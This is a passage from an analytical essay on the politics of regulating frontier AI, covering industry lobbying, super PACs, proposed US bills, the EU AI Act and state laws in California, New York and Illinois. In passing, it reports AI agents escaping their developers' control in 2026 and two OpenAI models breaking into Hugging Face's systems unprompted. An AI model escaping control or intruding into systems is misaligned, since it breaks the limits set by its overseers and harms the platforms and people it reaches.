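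Part of this spending is a response to the threat of regulation. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, which gives companies more to lobby about. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and during 2025 President Trump first relaxed and then lifted a ban on selling its advanced chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It is hard to tell whether the lobbying caused the change, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met Trump several times that year, and the president has his own views on trade. Members of both parties in Congress still attacked Huang in December 2026, at hearings on whether Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China, which he said he had not known about.

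*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for industry influence in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies swamp officials with technical material. The study does not cover private meetings or evidence that companies never release, which worried Casper and colleagues.

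### Attempts to override state laws

The industry has mainly asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Congress has refused several times. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, without offering federal rules in exchange. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

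The lopsided vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years had collapsed the day before, and once the provision was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. The real resistance came from Republican governors and state attorneys general, as well as Democrats. Some Republicans also wanted to keep their own states' laws protecting children or musicians. Still, even with a sympathetic president and a must-pass bill, the industry could not get what derivatives dealers got in 2000.

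House leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill late in 2025, then dropped the idea. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states kept their powers, but the risk of a lawsuit or lost grant gave them a reason to hesitate before using them.

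Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July 2026 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors said uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

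The dispute over preemption resembles the one that stalled federal privacy law. But it has affected the option to regulate differently, because each time preemption failed, the states remained free to act while Congress argued.

### Super PACs for and against regulation

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. It began with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

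A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later and supports stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for a related non-profit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal protections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has barred the non-profit from using the company's donations on elections.

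Totals for "AI money" combine donations from supporters and opponents of regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals ahead of the 2026 elections. That figure shows how much the donors care about AI policy, but not how much of the money went to opposing regulation.

The networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had co-written the state's law on frontier AI, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost the primary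 in June 2026.

Molly White, who studied Fairshake's record, said before the vote that one junior member would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates. Bores's defeat was a less clear warning to anyone who wants to regulate than Sherrod Brown's in 2024. The side supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much as the side attacking him, and the industry did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

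After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated from election filings that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to help the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, the industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

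Across the cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. In the closest races, most Republicans that either network supported lost, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than the candidates' views on AI. But the spending had failed to frighten many people. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

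Voters were also hostile to the industry for their own reasons. On the same day in November, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. A Gallup poll of more than 3,100 adults had found that 97 percent supported regulating AI. That result is weak evidence of which rules people want or how much they care, and someone who objects to a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion about testing models. But politicians need not make these distinctions. Being photographed with AI executives is now a political risk for candidates, which it was not when Congress began debating preemption.

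### A voluntary accord and three bills

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The warning was about future models, so a government following the option model could have waited for evidence. More direct evidence came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control and employees of AI companies warned the public about the dangers. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders that recent incidents had included cybersecurity crimes. They asked Congress to require standards and independent audits, and to let states go further.

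Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. No statute requires the companies to keep these promises, and a future president could let the accord lapse.

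The accord could help or hinder a later law. Auditors who gain experience now would make a mandatory scheme easier to run, and their findings could give a government the evidence it is waiting for, if officials see them. But legislators may feel less urgency once companies have promised to behave. The FTC's reliance on similar promises about privacy in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

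| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions |

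The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is based on the same idea.

None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. In 17 months the debate had moved from a ten-year ban on state rules, with nothing in return, to federal rules that states could exceed. But the FRONTIER Act became stronger partly by losing its Republican co-author, Obernolte, which may have made it less likely to pass. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in December, but Obernolte had not signed on to the revised version.

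Anthropic's own proposal also suggests that AI companies do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation. A draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) found it weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model, and states could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Its provisions on company security and automated research were stronger. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was not precise enough and would change. Anthropic's preference for regulation it could accept is consistent with Stigler's theory.

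### Whether the window is closing or opening

Congress had passed no binding statute on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. This alone is weak evidence that the option to regulate had expired, because the summer's incidents were only a few months old and even the car safety law took almost 18 months.

The case that the window for regulation is closing rests more on dependence on the industry and foreign rivalry than on election spending. Each new contract or data centre increases the number of people who would lose from a strict limit. Leading the Future says it opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and this argument can persuade legislators who have never taken its money. Even Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, which is why his plan needs international inspections. Rules on audits or incident reports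 are easier to defend against this objection than a pause, because they slow companies down less.

The politics of the past year have favored regulation. Congress rejected preemption of state AI laws, the industry's super PACs lost their most important contests, and bills that would have seemed extreme in 2025 now have sponsors. Democrats won control of both chambers (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so from January they can hold hearings and decide which bills get a vote. They will still need Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill they pass.

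Industry pressure is only one explanation for the delay so far. Before the midterms, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry policy group, said little energy was going into writing federal standards and the main argument had been over whether to spend much time on AI at all. The disagreement over preemption gave both parties a reason to wait for a better deal. Lobbying probably reinforced these obstacles, but nobody has measured by how much.

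The next Congress should provide a better test of whether fading attention or entrenchment explains the delay, because public concern is now high. A veto based on fear of China would be hard to classify, since a president might hold that view without encouragement from companies.

### How AI differs from the earlier industries

AI companies seek preemption, as tobacco and ride-hailing companies did, and have copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. Like the tobacco companies, they hold much of the evidence about their own products. But tobacco executives denied the danger under oath, while the leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that their products could be catastrophic. Those statements make it harder for their companies to argue later that there is nothing to regulate.

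The AI industry is also unusually divided. Philip Morris did not support FDA regulation of cigarettes until decades after the health evidence was clear, whereas Anthropic has funded advocates of AI rules from the start of the super PAC contest. An industry loses more political influence when its firms fund opposing sides than when some of them leave the lobbying to others. The companies could still unite behind a mild federal law that overrides the states.

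AI's users have not yet become a political force like Uber's passengers, perhaps because no serious bill would take their chatbots away. A limit on new frontier models could leave existing ones in service, as New York's licence freeze did with cars. Barnett's plan would let people keep using current models for this reason. Users' dependence would become a stronger obstacle to regulation if a widely used model proved dangerous, because the government would then have to withdraw it.

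The largest difference from tobacco is how fast the product changes. Cigarettes in 2009 were much the same as in 1964, so the FDA's new powers still applied to them. An AI law may become outdated before it takes effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. By the estimates Barnett cites, the computing power needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of 5 to 465 in that time. A limit on computing power set at enactment would therefore allow much more capable models by the time it took effect, unless the regulator could tighten it before then.

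## Early AI laws in the European Union and US states

While Congress argued about AI, the European Union and three US states passed laws on frontier models. The danger of entrenchment seems to favor legislating before an industry is strong, and these governments did so. Two of the state laws do not take effect until January 2027, and the other duties on frontier models are less than two years old, so there is more evidence about how governments wrote, weakened and extended these laws than about how well they work.

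### Europe's dispute over general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal put the heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. It had no specific rules for *general-purpose models*, the EU's term for models like GPT-4 that can do many kinds of tasks. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, passing its version by 499 votes to 28.

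Companies lobbied over the EU's AI Act before it passed. TIME reported that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the European Parliament's version of the act would make Europe less competitive.

The model rules came closest to failing that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris startup, would rival the American companies, and Germany had similar hopes for the startup Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral, owned shares in it and argued publicly against strict rules.

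Mistral was seven months old and had hardly any revenue, but it mattered because governments expected it to grow. This complicates the advice to legislate early, because an industry can have powerful supporters before it has money or users.

Negotiators agreed in December 2023 on binding duties in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. By outside estimates, few models besides GPT-4 exceeded that threshold at the time. The three governments failed to prevent binding duties, but the heaviest duties fell almost entirely on American companies. The act took effect in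 August 2024, with its duties starting on different dates.

### Model rules that started on time

The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime it relied on a voluntary code of practice that companies could sign to show how they would comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

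Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) describes the enforcement powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to its source code if necessary) and order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It imposes these fines itself, so a company cannot benefit from having its headquarters in a country with a lenient regulator, which critics say happened with data protection in Ireland.

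The office used the first of these powers within three weeks. On 24 August, it sent model providers formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The digital omnibus

The rest of the act did not take effect on schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a *digital omnibus*, a package of amendments that it called "targeted simplification measures" (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The package became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. The table shows the main changes in the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

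| Part of the AI Act | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring | Start moves from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Start moves from August 2027 to August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Mostly moves to a separate law on machinery |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must support it, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level |
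| Hidden marks in AI-generated content | Four more months for systems already on sale |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child abuse material | New bans on AI systems that produce them, from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | No change |

The omnibus left the frontier rules almost unchanged. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, but the Commission must still publish its assessment of each code. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties.

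The delay may leave some high-risk systems exempt long after the new start dates. A system already on sale when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the omnibus clarifies that the company can keep selling new units of the same model. Any high-risk system that reaches the market during the extra months can therefore stay exempt until such a change, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption matters more for a machine that stays in production for ten years than for software that companies redesign every few months.

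### Who wanted the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the model duties and the high-risk duties. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. The Commission publicly refused. Four months later it proposed to postpone the high-risk duties but not the model duties.

The official reason was that preparations were late. The AI Act relies on technical standards for the details of how companies should comply, and Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. According to the preamble to the omnibus, this delay and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Governments were partly responsible. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact, according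 to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* also mention the missing standards, and the latter adds that they made businesses worry about the August 2026 date.

The pattern of delay supports this explanation. Companies asked for relief from both sets of duties and got it only where the groundwork was missing. The code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025, three weeks before the model duties began, so the Commission had less reason to postpone them. If lobbying power had decided which duties were delayed, the richest companies would be expected to have won the pause they wanted most.

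Missing standards are a reason to postpone a duty, but they do not explain why the omnibus also softened the rule on staff knowledge and moved machinery to another law. Industry pressure and a wider worry about Europe's competitiveness explain those changes better. Missing standards and industry pressure also overlap as causes, because company employees and consultants write much of the standards, though nobody has shown that they slowed the work on purpose.

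The high-risk duties will now start on the new dates unless the EU changes the law again, so opponents would have to win another vote to stop or delay them. According to Christoph, the Commission proposed making the delay depend on whether standards were ready. The final text sets fixed dates instead, which removes one excuse for further delay. In the worked example, a government that passed a rule now, started it in the second period and dropped it if the technology proved harmless would gain as much as one that waited, with less risk of losing the rule. This protection is limited, because the EU amended the AI Act in less than eight months after taking more than three years to adopt it.

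### California's veto and the expert report

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to regulate frontier AI. It would have required companies to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before training it, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Before the bill passed, Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. After those changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

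Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later also covers models based on the amount of computing used to train them, so the same objection applies equally to it. But that law required much less of companies, so he probably cared more about the burden on them than about the threshold. It is harder to tell whether he was responding to lobbying or to his own view of the state's economy. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

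Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) endorsed no particular bill but argued that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely".

Their main example is internet security. The internet's designers built the early network for a small group of users who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying design alone. By the time the internet had become a commercial network with many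 owners, its weaknesses were effectively locked in.

This account is good evidence that a chance to fix a technology can disappear, but it offers little evidence about entrenched industries. In it, no company lobbied to keep the internet insecure. The design was hard to change because so many machines depended on it, which is closure through dependence. Openness also helped the internet spread, so stricter security at the start might have slowed that spread. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and oil companies to make a different point, that businesses can hide evidence while governments decide what to do.

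Their recommendations are milder than the warning might suggest. They favour published safety information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting harm, much like the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose. These measures would produce evidence for later decisions. Some evidence had already emerged since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. California's delay therefore had disadvantages but also provided information, as the option models predict.

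### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along the lines of the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also requires a report on each new frontier model and protects employees who raise concerns. It does not prohibit developers from releasing dangerous models. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the bill passed.

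New York's RAISE Act also became narrower at the governor's desk. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The technology industry campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that followed California's law closely, dropped the prohibition on release and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. The amendments kept a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's 15 days, and added a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. (Alex Bores, whom AI investors later spent heavily to keep out of Congress, was the bill's sponsor in the Assembly.)

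Illinois then went further than either state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers risks such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The table compares the three laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

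| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Prohibition on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audits | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
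| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
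| Start | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

### Weaker than the first bill, stronger than the first law

Every law that passed is weak compared with SB 1047. None lets a state keep a dangerous model off the market. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first violation that caused serious harm, even for the cheapest model it covered. That is ten times what SB 53 allows. The maximum fine for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is $3 million, which OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU limits fines to 3 percent of annual revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion.

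The later laws added duties beyond those in SB 53. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The industry was growing quickly at the time. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice its revenue in all of 2024, which was about $4 billion. That legislators added duties during this growth suggests that the industry's size alone did not decide what they could pass.

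The strictest of the three state laws came from Illinois, which fits the idea that entrenchment varies from place to place. California is home to most of the leading AI companies, and New York has many of their investors and business customers. In both states, a governor cut back or rejected what the legislature had passed. Illinois has much less of the industry, and its governor signed the stricter law. Three states are too few to establish a pattern, and Illinois also has a record of strict technology law, including its 2008 rules on fingerprints and face scans.

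The Illinois law was not a response to a scandal either. The General Assembly passed it on 27 May 2026, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, before that summer's best-known incidents with AI agents. The law's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, presented it in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* as a way to act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

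The first law probably made the next ones easier to pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. A company that already publishes a safety plan in California can reuse most of it in Illinois, so the audit is its main added cost. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audits as compliance audits, so an auditor can check whether a company has followed the law and its own plan without deciding whether its models are safe.

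OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed SB 315, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. One possible reason, based on Coate and Morris's model, is that OpenAI had already invested in complying with a similar law. A less flattering explanation, based on Stigler's theory, is that the companies had got the kind of law they could accept. The endorsement is evidence for both explanations, but it does not show that OpenAI would accept a law that could block a release.

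SB 53 was a weak rule that did not prevent a stronger one. But the stronger rule came from another state, so California's legislators may still feel that they have dealt with the problem. SB 315 bars cities and counties from making their own AI rules, leaving regulation to the state. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, neither New York nor Illinois lets members of the public sue under these laws, so enforcement depends on each state's attorney general.

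### What early law secured

The EU's 2024 legislation gave it an agency with legal powers before it needed them. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more people. If a model proves dangerous, the office can order its withdrawal without waiting for a new law. American states have gained less power, but their laws usefully require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to state officials. Auditors and courts can also hold a company to the promises in its published plan.

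These powers have not yet ensured that regulators learn about problems quickly. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it, and it is uncertain whether the break-in counted as a serious incident under the act.

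A statute also does not guarantee that officials will enforce it against powerful companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The AI Office also faces pressure from outside Europe. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation.

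Algorithmic progress may also make the thresholds outdated. The Commission can change the EU's figure of 10²⁵ calculations without a new act of Parliament, but the American figure of 10²⁶ is written into the state laws. The largest companies will probably stay above it because they keep training bigger models, but smaller developers could fall outside the laws.

The early laws also left open who would ultimately regulate AI. Congress can still override the state laws, and SB 315 already lets companies satisfy some of its requirements by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Crowell & Moring argue that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since a developer can hardly build a separate model for each state. That gives companies less to gain from a federal law that copies the states' rules, and more to gain from one that weakens them.
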